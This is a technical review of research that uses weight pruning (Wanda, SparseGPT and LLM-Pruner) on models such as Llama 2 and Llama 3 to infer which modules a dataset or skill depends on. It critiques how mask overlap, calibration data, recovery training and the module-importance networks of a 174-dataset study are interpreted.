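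The block strategy spares these layers. Ma and colleagues recommend leaving the first three and the last one unchanged, but their setting for a 20% cut removes 25% of the groups in layers 5 to 30, which leaves the first four and the last two of the 32 layers whole. The two percentages differ because, according to their code documentation, the setting counts groups, not parameters. Cutting 25% from 26 of the 32 layers removes about 20% of the weights in all layers.

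By default, LLM-Pruner also ranks groups only within their own module and removes a preset share, such as 2,752 of the 11,008 feed-forward groups in a layer. With these settings, every module in six layers keeps 100% of its weights and every module in the other 26 keeps 75%, whatever the calibration dataset. These percentages therefore don't show which modules the dataset depends on.

The same problem could affect the study of 174 datasets by Bhandari and colleagues, which used LLM-Pruner to compare the share of each module that survives pruning. They describe removing every weight that scores below a single threshold, which would make these shares informative. But they also write that they left the original algorithm unmodified, and its defaults would fix the shares in advance. For block pruning at 25%, they found two peaks in module sparsity, which they attribute to the separation of attention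 and feed-forward modules in the dependency graph. Leaving some layers unpruned could also produce two peaks by itself. For channel pruning they report a bell-shaped spread, even though a channel cut as Ma and colleagues define it removes the same share of every module. This suggests that their procedure differed from the one Ma and colleagues published.

### Surviving a cut and being critical

Surviving pruning means more at higher sparsity. At 25% sparsity, a model with 6.74 billion weights keeps about 5 billion, including a weight that scores higher than only 30% of the others. The top 1% contains about 67 million weights, each scoring higher than 99% of the model's weights.

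Bhandari and colleagues call every weight above their cutoff essential, but at 25% sparsity this only means that the weight does not score in the lowest quarter. Two masks that each keep 75% of a model's weights must share at least half of the model's weights, even if the two datasets require completely different abilities, whereas two masks that each keep only the top 1% could share none.

Experiments at several sparsity levels show that many of the weights that remain after pruning are unnecessary. Sun and colleagues used Wanda to prune two language models, OPT-13B and Pythia-12B, and measured perplexity at each level.

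| Weights removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 10.09 | 10.07 | 10.09 | 10.63 | 11.42 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.59 | 8.59 | 8.60 | 8.85 | 9.31 | 11.27 |

Raising OPT-13B's sparsity from 20% to 30% removes another tenth of its weights but barely changes perplexity, so those weights weren't critical for predicting this text. The 20% cut alone would not have revealed this. A cut can also remove too many weights to be informative. With Wanda, LLaMA-7B's perplexity rises from 7.26 at 50% sparsity to 84.50 at 70%. Structured pruning reaches this point at lower sparsity. After LLM-Pruner removed half of LLaMA-7B, average accuracy was 42.13%, not far above guessing, so the remaining half isn't sufficient for those tests.

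A sweep over sparsity levels therefore gives more information than a single cut. Suppose a researcher prunes one copy of a model on arithmetic and another on reading questions, and tests each on its own task. If arithmetic fails at 30% sparsity and reading at 60%, a single cut at 25% would make the two tasks look equally robust. A sweep would show that the model can lose many more weights before it fails at reading. It would also show whether a difference between two modules persists at every level or appears only at one arbitrary threshold.

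Such a sweep is easiest to interpret if each mask removes everything the previous one did, plus more. A fixed ranking guarantees this, but Wanda doesn't. It prunes the model from the first layer to the last and scores each layer on inputs from the layers it has already pruned, so the ranking in later layers can change with the sparsity level. *From Local to Global* gets nested models by removing structures in several steps and never restoring them. This schedule keeps accuracy more stable at high sparsity than a single large cut. But scores computed partway through it describe a partly pruned model, which matters to a researcher looking for a capability in the original one.

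### Training after pruning

Compression methods often train the pruned model further to restore its performance. Ma and colleagues trained small additional matrices on about 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, then added them to the existing weight matrices. This raised the average score of their pruned LLaMA-7B from 56.69% to 59.23%. With 2.59 million examples, a pruned model reached 62.36%, close to the intact model's 63.25%. On BoolQ, the pruned model scored 76.57% and the intact model 73.18%.

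Training a model after pruning is good for compression but makes it harder to locate a capability. If a pruned model passes a test only after training, the retained weights may have been insufficient, and the training may have supplied what was missing. Preserving the original ability can't explain the BoolQ result, because the score ended up higher than before pruning.

Recovery training can also hide a poor choice of weights. With 20% of LLaMA-13B removed, selecting groups by magnitude averaged 51.08% before recovery training, and LLM-Pruner's gradient-based score averaged 61.79%. After training, the averages were 62.12% and 64.02%. The gap shrank from almost 11 percentage points to less than 2, so someone who saw only the trained models might conclude that the two rankings were about equally good.

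Keeping the mask fixed during training doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining weights still change. Sun and colleagues trained all the remaining weights of a half-pruned LLaMA-7B this way, which lowered its perplexity from 7.26 to 5.98. The improvement shows that a network with only the remaining connections can learn to predict text well, but not that the original weights of those connections already did so. To locate a capability, it is safer to test the pruned model before any recovery training. LLM-Pruner makes this easy because it runs the training as a separate step.

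## What changes when the model is pruned on a different dataset

Pruning can show which weights a dataset depends on only if a different dataset would produce a different mask. Different datasets may produce the same mask because part of each score, such as the weight's size in Wanda, comes from the weights alone. To measure how much the data matter, researchers either compare the masks or prune copies of a model on several datasets and test each copy on tasks that do and don't match its dataset.

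### How much two masks share by chance

A common measure of similarity between two masks is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. It is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they keep no weights in common.

Even random masks can overlap a lot. If two masks each keep a random 75% of the weights, both keep 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of all positions, and both remove 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. The other 93.75% of positions are kept by at least one mask, so the overlap is 56.25 / 93.75 = 0.6. In general, the chance overlap at sparsity s is (1 − s)/(1 + s). Comparing the removed weights instead of the retained ones requires a different formula.

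| Sparsity | Positions both masks keep by chance | Chance overlap of retained weights | Chance overlap of removed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56.25% | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.25% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.98 |

At 25% sparsity, an overlap of 0.6 between two tasks is therefore no evidence that they use the same weights. Bhandari and colleagues used this sparsity in their block pruning for 174 datasets.

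*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) reports this chance level alongside the overlaps it measured. It studies active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next training examples for people to label, and compares the masks that result from six strategies for choosing them. At 95% sparsity, the masks overlapped roughly ten times as much as random ones would. The paper concludes that the strategies share a core of parameters, and that each adds a comparatively large number of its own that the task doesn't need.

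For language models, masks from two datasets can easily overlap more than chance would predict. If all inputs to a module had the same norm, Wanda would rank its weights by size alone, and any two datasets would give identical masks. A high overlap may therefore come from the part of the score that doesn't depend on the data. Two samples from one dataset rarely give exactly the same mask, so the practical upper limit is their overlap rather than 1. If two samples of German text give masks with an overlap of 0.85, while German and Chinese text give 0.80, only the drop of 0.05 can be due to the language.

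Small samples make this noise worse. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) scored whole blocks of LLaMA-3-8B on web text, instructions, mathematics and code. The scores began to settle after about 500 examples, and the remaining differences did not change which blocks counted as relevant. Scores for single weights may need more examples, since a block's score combines the effects of many weights.

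*Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) accounts for the noise in its comparison. It draws five calibration samples per condition, tests the pruned models on the same 200 articles, and resamples both the calibration samples and the articles to compute an interval for the difference. In one comparison on a Qwen model, only one of the five samples changed which blocks the method selected, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

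### Pruning on one language and testing on another

In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested matched and unmatched calibration in seven languages. They removed half of the weights from Llama 3 and Aya 23, a family of models with strong multilingual training, using Wanda or SparseGPT. Each calibration dataset contained 512 passages of web text in one language, and they repeated the pruning with five samples. The table gives the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after pruning with Wanda.

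| Test language | Intact model | Pruned on the same language | Pruned on the best other language | Pruned on the worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.7 | 30.1 | 34.6 (Russian) | 44.5 (English) |
| Chinese | 14.2 | 31.6 | 32.9 (Russian) | 38.4 (Swahili) |
| English | 10.2 | 16.5 | 17.1 (German, Spanish) | 18.8 (Swahili) |
| German | 10.7 | 16.8 | 18.0 (Russian) | 20.0 (Chinese) |
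| Russian | 9.2 | 15.0 | 16.2 (German) | 18.3 (English) |
| Spanish | 12.9 | 19.2 | 21.0 (German) | 23.1 (Arabic) |
| Swahili | 11.6 | 28.7 | 36.8 (Spanish) | 42.1 (English) |

Calibrating on the language being tested gave the lowest perplexity every time, so the mask depends on the data, but the size of the effect varies by language. For Arabic, calibrating on English instead of Arabic caused a further increase in perplexity almost as large as the increase from pruning itself. For English, calibrating on German or Spanish instead of English raised perplexity by only 0.6, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

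SparseGPT produced larger gaps than Wanda. Perplexity on Arabic was 19.1 after calibration on Arabic and 39.8 after calibration on English. Part of this gap comes from the mask, and part comes from SparseGPT fitting the remaining weights to the calibration data. Wanda leaves those weights unchanged, so its results are better evidence about which weights a dataset depends on.

Matched calibration helped less reliably on questions about science, reading, general knowledge and common sense. The matched language gave the best score in 58.3% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 45.8% for Aya 23. It would come first about 14% of the time if language made no difference, so matching does help. But for Aya 23 with Wanda, the figure was only 29.2%.

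Calibrating on the language of the test did not always give the best score. On Chinese reading questions, the Llama 3 copy pruned with Wanda and calibrated on Chinese scored 44.7%, the lowest of the seven, while the one calibrated on German scored 48.2%, the highest. The intervals around these scores extend almost 3 percentage points on each side, so the order could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an advantage from calibrating on Chinese. With SparseGPT, calibrating on equal parts of all seven languages gave 59.7% on Spanish reading questions, compared with 58.8% for Spanish alone.

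Kurz and colleagues also compared SparseGPT masks for Llama 3 8B, using three calibration samples per language. For each language, they divided the number of weights removed in all three masks by the number removed in at least one. Three random masks at 50% sparsity would score about 0.14 (0.125 / 0.875). They then compared German, English and Chinese using only the weights that all three samples of a language had removed. This reduces sampling noise, but it means one can't simply subtract the overlap between languages from the overlap within a language.

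In the first layer, the overlap between languages was above 0.95 for the query, key and value projections. For the attention output and feed-forward down projections, the overlap was lower, particularly in the early layers. It peaked in layers 3 to 15 and then fell again. The researchers infer that early and late layers handle signals specific to a language, while middle layers handle signals that languages share. The evidence from the output projection is weaker because its masks also varied between samples of the same language, especially after layer 20. Some of its apparent sensitivity to language may be variation between samples, which three samples were too few to remove.

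### Matching the calibration data to the task

If the mask captured what a task requires, pruning a model on the task's own data should usually give the best score on that task. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) pruned 14 models with three methods and nine calibration datasets, then tested them on 24 datasets. The table shows accuracy on the six datasets used for both calibration and testing, averaged over the three methods and sparsities of 25% and 50%.

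| Test | Pruned on the same dataset | Best of the nine | Worst of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 33.22% | 33.41% (WikiText2) | 30.45% (SST2) |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 65.00% | 66.22% (WikiText2) | 62.33% (SST2) |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 70.52% | 71.81% (C4) | 68.34% (WNLI) |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 57.94% | 59.01% (BoolQ) | 57.56% (WNLI) |
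| SST2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 64.54% | 68.80% (ARC-E) | 64.54% (SST2) |
| WNLI (working out what pronouns refer to) | 47.27% | 47.27% (WNLI) | 46.42% (SST2) |

Calibrating on matched data gave the best score only on WNLI, where all nine scores are within one percentage point of each other and below the 50% expected from guessing. On SST2 it gave the worst score. General text, from Wikipedia (WikiText2) or the wider web (C4), did better than matched data on five of the six tests.

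Differences between models are much larger than the averages suggest. With Wanda, LLaMA-3-8B classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 96.90% accuracy after calibration on PTB, a collection of newspaper text, but only 50.00% after calibration on SST2, even though SST2 also consists of positive and negative reviews. Accuracy for the older LLaMA-7B was 50.01% with PTB, 53.53% with SST2 and 63.94% with the easier science questions. Ding and colleagues attribute the losses on sentiment to the removal of relevant neurons, citing one whose activation on the word "badly" fell from 0.2112 to 0.0084. That doesn't explain why the best calibration dataset changes from model to model.

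They describe tests of semantic similarity and logical reasoning as relatively insensitive to the calibration data, and suggest that these tests rely on more general patterns. Some of the tests may only look insensitive because the models scored close to chance. On WIC, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, all nine averages lie between 49.78% and 50.30%. LLaMA-7B scored 49.92% with only 10% of its weights removed, so no choice of calibration data could have lowered its score much.

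Wang and colleagues compared calibration on MMLU, SIQA (questions about social situations) and C4. They removed half the weights with their layer-adjusted version of Wanda.

| Test | Calibration dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | MMLU | 35.16% | 44.92% | 34.77% |
| MMLU | SIQA | 34.77% | 40.23% | 29.30% |
| MMLU | C4 | 33.98% | 43.75% | 30.08% |
| SIQA | SIQA | 41.02% | 55.08% | 56.64% |
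| SIQA | MMLU | 42.19% | 54.30% | 56.64% |
| SIQA | C4 | 43.36% | 57.03% | 50.39% |

Calibrating on MMLU gave the best MMLU score on all three models. On the SIQA test, calibrating on general web text did better than calibrating on SIQA for both Llama 2 models, while SIQA and MMLU calibration tied for Llama 3. The Llama 3 copies pruned with SIQA and MMLU also have identical scores on two other tests, although their perplexities differ, so the table may contain an error. The scores move in steps of 1/256, which suggests 256 questions per test. If so, the gap between MMLU and SIQA calibration on the MMLU test ranges from 1 to 14 questions.

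This study presents its results as evidence that a pruned copy performs better on tasks related to its calibration data than on unrelated ones. The advantage on MMLU is consistent with this, but the SIQA results give it little support.

Other work prunes a model for a particular use without measuring the effect of pruning on the wrong data. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove rows and columns that matter little for a chosen language, domain and task. They measure a row's importance by how much the layer's output changes without it, and delete only what falls below the threshold for all three. After losing 25% of its parameters, Llama 3 8B kept 92% of its performance on summarising Korean legal texts, 83% on English medical questions and 94% on judging the sentiment of Chinese shopping reviews.

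General-purpose pruning methods did far worse than customised pruning. Over several multilingual tests, the customised copies of Llama 3 8B averaged 38.9, the best general-purpose method 15.5 and the intact model 46.7. But the methods also differ in what they remove; ShortGPT, for instance, removes whole layers. The advantage could therefore come from removing smaller parts of the model rather than from the choice of data. The comparison included no copies pruned for the wrong language, domain or task, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

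The customised copies also kept abilities outside their speciality. The German copy of Llama 3 8B kept about 84% of the intact model's score on German tests and 80% on general tests in English. However, Zhao and colleagues used English versions of the tasks to decide which parts to keep, so the English result does not really show how the copy performs in a language that the pruning data left out.

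Puccioni (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, used Wanda to make separate pruned copies for Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript. The study reports acceptable accuracy compared with the full models, and evidence that tasks from different domains activate distinct regions. Good accuracy on Python would show that the retained weights are sufficient for Python. They are specific to Python only if the Python copy also does better on Python than a copy calibrated on Java. To support the claim about distinct regions, the weights retained for different programming languages must overlap less than those retained for two samples of the same language.

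### Which layers differ between datasets

Wang and colleagues also compared datasets without removing any weights. For each text, they computed their activation measure, |w·g|, for every weight, using the gradient of the model's score for its most likely next token. They then compared two texts by the cosine similarity of their activations a and b:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²).

The similarity is 1 if the activations of the two texts are proportional. Because activations can't be negative, even very different texts usually have a similarity well above 0. For example, with two weights, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a similarity of 6/10 = 0.6, even though the weight with the higher activation is different in each text. The values therefore need a baseline, which the study provides by also comparing texts from the same dataset.

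In Llama 2 7B, texts from different datasets had fairly similar activations in the first 12 layers, especially in layer 2, and less similar ones in later layers. Texts from the same dataset had about equally similar activations across all layers. Qwen-7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B showed the same tendency. The researchers suggest that the shallow layers provide general understanding while the deep layers contain parameters for particular tasks. The deep layers may also differ because they are closer to the output, and different kinds of text, such as computer programs and exam answers, usually have different next tokens.

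The similarities are averages over layers 20 to 30 of Llama 2 7B. The table shows six of the nine datasets, including PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| | HellaSwag | MMLU | SIQA | PIQA | HumanEval | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| MMLU | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| SIQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
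| PIQA | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| HumanEval | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| C4 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The programming problems in HumanEval differ most from the other datasets, as expected if related datasets use related weights. Other values fit this explanation less well. HellaSwag, SIQA and PIQA all test common sense, but HellaSwag and SIQA are much closer to the exam questions of MMLU than to PIQA. The low values for C4 show why the baseline matters. Passages from C4 are no more similar to each other than to most of the other datasets, probably because web text is so varied.

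A check on single sentences gave mixed results. STS-B is a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between these ratings and the activation similarities was 0.66 in Llama 2 7B and 0.30 in the original LLaMA-7B. Sentences with similar meanings also tend to share words, so even the higher correlation may partly reflect shared words.

### Language, length or answer format instead of ability

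Two datasets that test different abilities usually differ in other ways too, and any of these could change the mask. In the multilingual experiment, Kurz and colleagues separated each layer's output into a part specific to a language and a part that languages share, using 900 reading passages with the same content in every language. Calibrating on the matched language reduced the damage to the language-specific part in early, final and some middle layers. The damage to the shared part was about the same whatever the calibration language. This would explain why matched calibration improved perplexity more reliably than question answering. Unlike the passages, the calibration texts weren't translations of each other, so they may also have differed in subject.

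The length of the calibration passages can also matter. In one set of runs by Ding and colleagues, increasing it from 64 to 2,048 tokens lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 75.23% to 57.83%, and on the easier science questions from 71.17% to 63.38%. They concluded from averages, however, that length has little effect. Still, a dataset of short film reviews and one of long articles could give different masks just because their passages differ in length, unless the researcher makes the passages equally long. Wang and colleagues did this by joining questions from MMLU or SIQA into long texts and cutting them to a fixed length.

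Answer format is harder to rule out as a reason for the similarity between datasets. The activation measure uses the most likely next token, so for a question with lettered options it largely reflects which weights help to produce a letter. If HellaSwag, MMLU and SIQA all asked the model for a letter, that could explain their similarity better than their subjects do. The study suggests that a slight rise in similarity between BoolQ and MMLU in the last layers could come from the fact that both ask the model to select an answer.

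Format may also distort the test scores. The intact Llama 3 8B model scored 72.2% on Spanish reading questions but only 42.1% on the same questions in English. After Wanda, calibrated on German, removed half of its weights, it scored 70.1% in English. The intact model probably struggled with the form of the prompt or the answer, and pruning happened to change that, since pruning is unlikely to have taught it to read English. Similarly, LLaMA-7B scored about 50% on Yelp reviews after it was pruned using newspaper text for calibration. This need not mean that pruning removed its ability to recognize sentiment, because in another run it scored 50.02% with only 10% of its weights removed.

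Pruning on the same subjects in different formats would help to separate these explanations. One could prune a model on arithmetic and history questions, using multiple-choice and open versions of equal length and several samples of each combination. If the masks for multiple-choice arithmetic overlapped more with those for multiple-choice history than with those for open arithmetic, the format would matter more than the subject.

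## How 174 datasets were mapped onto the parts of Llama 2

Comparing a few datasets can show that the mask depends on the data, but not which abilities account for the differences. Bhandari and colleagues used 174 datasets to try to find out. They pruned Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, all with about 7 billion parameters, separately on each dataset, and had another language model list the cognitive skills that each dataset requires. They combined the pruning results with these lists to estimate which skills go with which modules. They then tested whether training the modules linked to a dataset's skills works better than training other modules.

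The study came out as a preprint in August 2025, and the website of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS also lists it. A bibliography of first author Kushal Raj Bhandari's work up to 2025 includes no journal version.

### Labelling the questions with skills

The researchers sorted 53 skills from psychology and neuroscience into four categories: memory (which here includes attention and processing speed), executive function (such as planning, reasoning and impulse control), language, and social cognition. The datasets consist of multiple-choice questions from six collections, including MMLU, BIG-bench and TruthfulQA. Many cover a narrow subject or task, such as electrical engineering or spotting the odd metaphor.

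For up to 100 questions per dataset, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the question and the list of skills, and asked which skills were needed to answer it. They recorded the counts in a table with a row for each of the 53 skills and a column for each of the 174 datasets. If GPT-3.5 named working memory for 60 of a dataset's questions, the entry for that skill and dataset is 60.

These labels record what GPT-3.5 associates with a question, which may differ from what Llama 2 does to answer it. Some of the skills, such as visual processing speed and echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound just heard), have no obvious counterpart in a model that only reads text. GPT-3.5 also assigned a few skills more often than the rest, especially reasoning, working memory, problem-solving and planning. Most exam questions plausibly need all four, so these labels do little to distinguish the datasets.

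### The importance of a module

For each dataset, the researchers pruned the models with LLM-Pruner, using both the block and the channel strategy at several levels of sparsity. Tracking billions of separate weights would have taken too much compute, so they recorded only what happened to each module. The importance of a module for a dataset is

(1 − |change in accuracy|) × share of the module's weights retained.

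The change in accuracy is the difference between the model's scores on the dataset before and after pruning. If a module keeps 80% of its weights and accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, the module's importance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If accuracy falls by 30 points instead, the module's importance is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

Several consequences of the formula are true by definition and are not findings of the study. One is that the accuracy factor can't help locate the modules a dataset depends on, because it is the same for every module. Suppose module A keeps 80% of its weights and module B keeps 60%. After a 10-point drop in accuracy, they score 0.72 and 0.54. After a 30-point drop, they score 0.56 and 0.42. A scores a third higher than B either way. The factor only determines how much the dataset counts when the researchers add up the results of all 174 datasets.

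The factor makes more sense as a measure of trust in the mask than as a measure of how much the modules contribute to the task. If the pruned copy can no longer answer the questions, the weights it retains aren't sufficient for the task, and the mask should count for less. Bhandari and colleagues instead justify the factor by arguing that when accuracy drops sharply, the modules contribute less to solving the task. The opposite conclusion seems at least as natural, since a sharp drop means that pruning removed weights the task needed.

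Even as a measure of trust, the factor can give more weight to the wrong datasets. Suppose the intact model can only guess on a set of four-option questions and scores 25%. The pruned copy also scores 25%, so the factor is 1. On another dataset, accuracy falls from 65% to 35%, so the factor is 0.7. The first dataset gets more weight, although the model never had the ability it tests.

Gains also lower the factor as much as losses do, because it uses the absolute change. A pruned copy that scores 10 points above the original gets the same factor, 0.9, as one that scores 10 points below it. Such gains do occur. The pruned Llama 3 model, for example, did far better on English reading questions than the intact one.

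For Llama 2 at 25% pruning, the researchers plotted the average importance of all modules against the change in accuracy. They found a negative correlation and present it as an empirical result about how much the modules contribute, but the importance formula nearly guarantees it. If pruning always removes 25% of the weights, modules keep about 75% on average whatever the dataset, so their average importance depends mainly on the change in accuracy.

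| Change in accuracy | Accuracy factor | Average importance at 75% retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.750 |
| 10 points worse | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| 10 points better | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| 30 points worse | 0.7 | 0.525 |

The average can differ slightly from these values because it counts large and small modules equally. But copies pruned at random would show much the same correlation, so the correlation is not evidence that the scores reflect anything about the datasets.

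The paper is also inconsistent about whether a module that loses more weights is more or less important for a dataset. It defines sparsity as the share of a module's weights that pruning removed, and its importance formula gives higher scores to modules that lost fewer. But when comparing datasets, it treats higher sparsity as a sign that the dataset affects the module more. A third passage describes a higher sparsity ratio as less pruning.

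### The comparison with random pruning

To check that the pruned copies reflect their datasets, the researchers compared them with randomly pruned copies of Llama 2. Each copy has one sparsity value per module. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce these values to a few numbers that capture most of the variation, and grouped datasets with similar values into clusters. They then applied Hotelling's T-squared test, which checks whether two groups' averages differ across several measures at once. All the clusters differed significantly from each other and from the randomly pruned copies. The researchers concluded that the pruning method captures how the model processes particular datasets.

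The difference from random pruning is weak evidence for that conclusion. Any score that consistently keeps the same modules will produce pruned models that differ from randomly pruned ones, even if the score is computed without the data, as magnitude is. If all 174 datasets had given the same mask, that mask would probably have differed from random pruning too.

The differences between clusters are also less informative than they look, because the researchers tested the clusters on the same values they had used to form them. Splitting 100 people into a taller and a shorter half and then testing whether the halves differ in height would give a tiny p-value, even though all 100 came from one population. A better test would compare the difference between datasets with the difference between two samples of the same dataset.

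The retained shares must have varied between datasets, because there would have been nothing to cluster if LLM-Pruner's defaults had fixed the shares in advance. The significance tests don't show how much they varied.

### Linking skills to modules

The researchers now had one table linking skills to datasets and another linking datasets to modules. To link each skill to each module, they multiplied the number of questions in a dataset that need the skill by the module's importance for that dataset, then added up the products over all datasets. Network researchers call this a projection. For example, a module gets a strong link to empathy if it is important for datasets with many questions that need empathy.

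In an invented example with two datasets, arithmetic problems and questions about stories, module A keeps 80% of its weights for arithmetic and 70% for stories. Module B keeps 70% for arithmetic and 80% for stories. Accuracy falls by 10 points on both datasets.

| | Arithmetic | Stories | Link to module A | Link to module B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need reasoning | 90 | 40 | 90.0 | 85.5 |
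| Questions that need reading | 10 | 80 | 57.6 | 63.9 |
| Importance of module A | 0.72 | 0.63 | | |
| Importance of module B | 0.63 | 0.72 | | |

The link between reasoning and module A, for instance, is 90 × 0.72 + 40 × 0.63 = 90.0. Module B keeps more of its weights for stories, the dataset where reading matters most, but its link to reasoning is much stronger than its link to reading because reasoning has 130 labels in total and reading has only 90. If both modules had an importance of 0.675 for both datasets, the links would be 87.75 for reasoning and 60.75 for reading. The pruning results therefore shift each link by only about 3% to 5%, while the labels make reasoning's links over 40% stronger than reading's.

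Subtracting each module's average importance before summing would remove most of this problem. Module A's importance would then be +0.045 for arithmetic and −0.045 for stories, and module B's would be the reverse. Reasoning would have a link of +2.25 to module A and −2.25 to module B, while reading would have a link of −3.15 to A and +3.15 to B. Reasoning would then be tied to A and reading to B, which the original links did not show.

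Bhandari and colleagues used the uncorrected links to build two further networks, one of skills and one of modules. To link two skills, they multiplied the skills' links to each module and added up the products. In the example, reasoning and reading have a link of 90.0 × 57.6 + 85.5 × 63.9, or about 10,647. They linked modules in the same way, adding up the products over all skills. Two modules therefore have a strong link if both are important for datasets that need the same skills.

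These steps can't produce more information about the model than the retained shares contain. If each module kept the same share, r, for every dataset, the link between a skill and a module would be n × r, where n is the skill's total number of labels after weighting each dataset by its accuracy factor. All skills would then have the same pattern of links over the modules, differing only in overall strength. The link between two skills would be proportional to the product of their label totals, so it would depend on how often GPT-3.5 named them and not on where Llama 2 processes them. The real shares varied, but the smaller the variation, the closer the study comes to this extreme.

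### Finding communities in the networks

The researchers next looked for communities, which are groups of skills or modules with strong links to each other and weaker links to the rest. They used the Louvain algorithm, a common method for large networks. According to *Knowledge Graph and Large Language Model-Based Analysis of fMRI Brain Functional Neuroimaging*, it searches for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity measures how much stronger the links inside the groups are than one would expect from the total strength of each member's links.

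The algorithm begins with every item in its own group. It moves one item at a time into a neighbouring group if that raises the modularity. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single item and starts again. The result can depend on the order of the moves, so for the module network the researchers ran it 100 times and based the final communities on how often each pair of modules ended up in the same group. They had already removed some links from the networks because nearly every item was linked to every other. This step also involves chance.

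Modularity corrects for some skills having more labels than others, but little structure may remain after this correction. In the extreme case where each module keeps the same share for every dataset, the link between two skills is exactly as strong as their overall strengths predict. Every grouping would then have a modularity of 0, and any communities the algorithm returned would come from the random thinning.

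### Do the skills group as psychologists group them?

If Llama 2 were organised like the categories in the list of skills, planning and reasoning should end up in one community, for example, and reading and writing in another. The researchers tested this with the adjusted Rand score, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones average 0.

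Suppose the categories put planning with reasoning and reading with writing, but the communities put planning with reading and reasoning with writing. The two groupings agree on only two of the six possible pairs, or 33%. Random groupings into two pairs would agree on 56% on average. The score is (0.33 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or −0.5, which is worse than chance.

For the 53 skills, the adjusted Rand score stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 in all three models, with both pruning strategies and at every level of sparsity. Adjusted mutual information, which is also corrected for chance, ranged from about −0.05 to 0.10. The Jaccard overlap never exceeded 0.15. It is the number of pairs of skills placed together in both groupings, divided by the number placed together in at least one. It isn't corrected for chance, which alone would give about 0.15 if the communities were similar in size to the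 four categories. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the communities match the cognitive categories no better than a random grouping would.

They take this as a sign that language models don't organise skills the way psychologists do. But the labels alone could produce the same result. If GPT-3.5 often names working memory and problem-solving for the same questions, the two skills will have similar links to every module, whatever the model does internally. Since working memory belongs to the memory category and problem-solving to executive function, a community that contains both will lower the agreement. A simple check would be to look for communities using only the table of skills and datasets. If the same communities appeared, they would reflect the labels rather than Llama 2.

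### The communities of modules

The results for modules were more positive. The paper reports distinct communities of modules, each with a skill profile that lists how strongly its modules are linked to each skill. These profiles partly resemble the organisation of bird and small-mammal brains, where functions are distributed but interconnected. However, some difference between the profiles would be expected because the method forms the communities from those same links. One could test this by shuffling the skill labels among the datasets and repeating the analysis. If the differences are meaningful, the real labels should give clearly more distinct profiles than the shuffled ones.

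The researchers also used the participation coefficient to measure how widely each module's links spread over the communities. The coefficient is 0 if all of a module's links stay within its own community and 0.75 if they spread evenly over four. Most modules had values between 0.6 and 1.0, so they had strong links to several communities. The researchers interpret this as integration across the network. They found that modules had more clearly defined roles with block pruning than with channel pruning. Modules tended to be either central to one community or connected to several with block pruning, whereas nearly all were widely connected with channel pruning.

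However, modules can have high participation without interacting. If every module in a network has equally strong links to all others, participation is high because the links are spread evenly. In this study, a link means that two modules kept many weights for datasets with similar skill labels, whereas links in brain networks usually stand for nerve fibres or for activity that rises and falls together. Two modules could therefore have a strong link even if neither used the other's output.

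### Training only the matching modules

The study tested the map most directly by training parts of the models. If the modules in a community specialise in certain skills, training them on a dataset that needs those skills should help more than training other modules. For each community, the researchers chose the datasets with the closest skill profiles and fine-tuned the models on them in three ways. They trained only the community's modules, only a random set of similar modules, or all modules.

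The random set had the same number and types of modules as the community, at nearly the same depth. If the community contained the query projection of layer 12, for example, the random set would contain a query projection one or two layers away that didn't belong to the community. Comparing the two sets is therefore a good test of whether the exact choice of modules matters.

Training the community improved accuracy about as much as training the random set, with no significant difference between them, and training all modules worked best. This was true of all three models and both pruning strategies. The weights in the communities changed more during training than those in the random sets, which the researchers interpret as greater sensitivity, but this brought no additional gain in accuracy. They conclude that language models distribute knowledge across modules instead of storing it in strictly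 specialised ones, and that fine-tuning should take advantage of this rather than target particular modules.

The larger changes to the weights are hard to interpret. The researchers argue that these changes reflect larger gradients, since the learning rate was the same throughout. But the training method, AdamW, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight whose gradients are consistently ten times larger doesn't move ten times as far.

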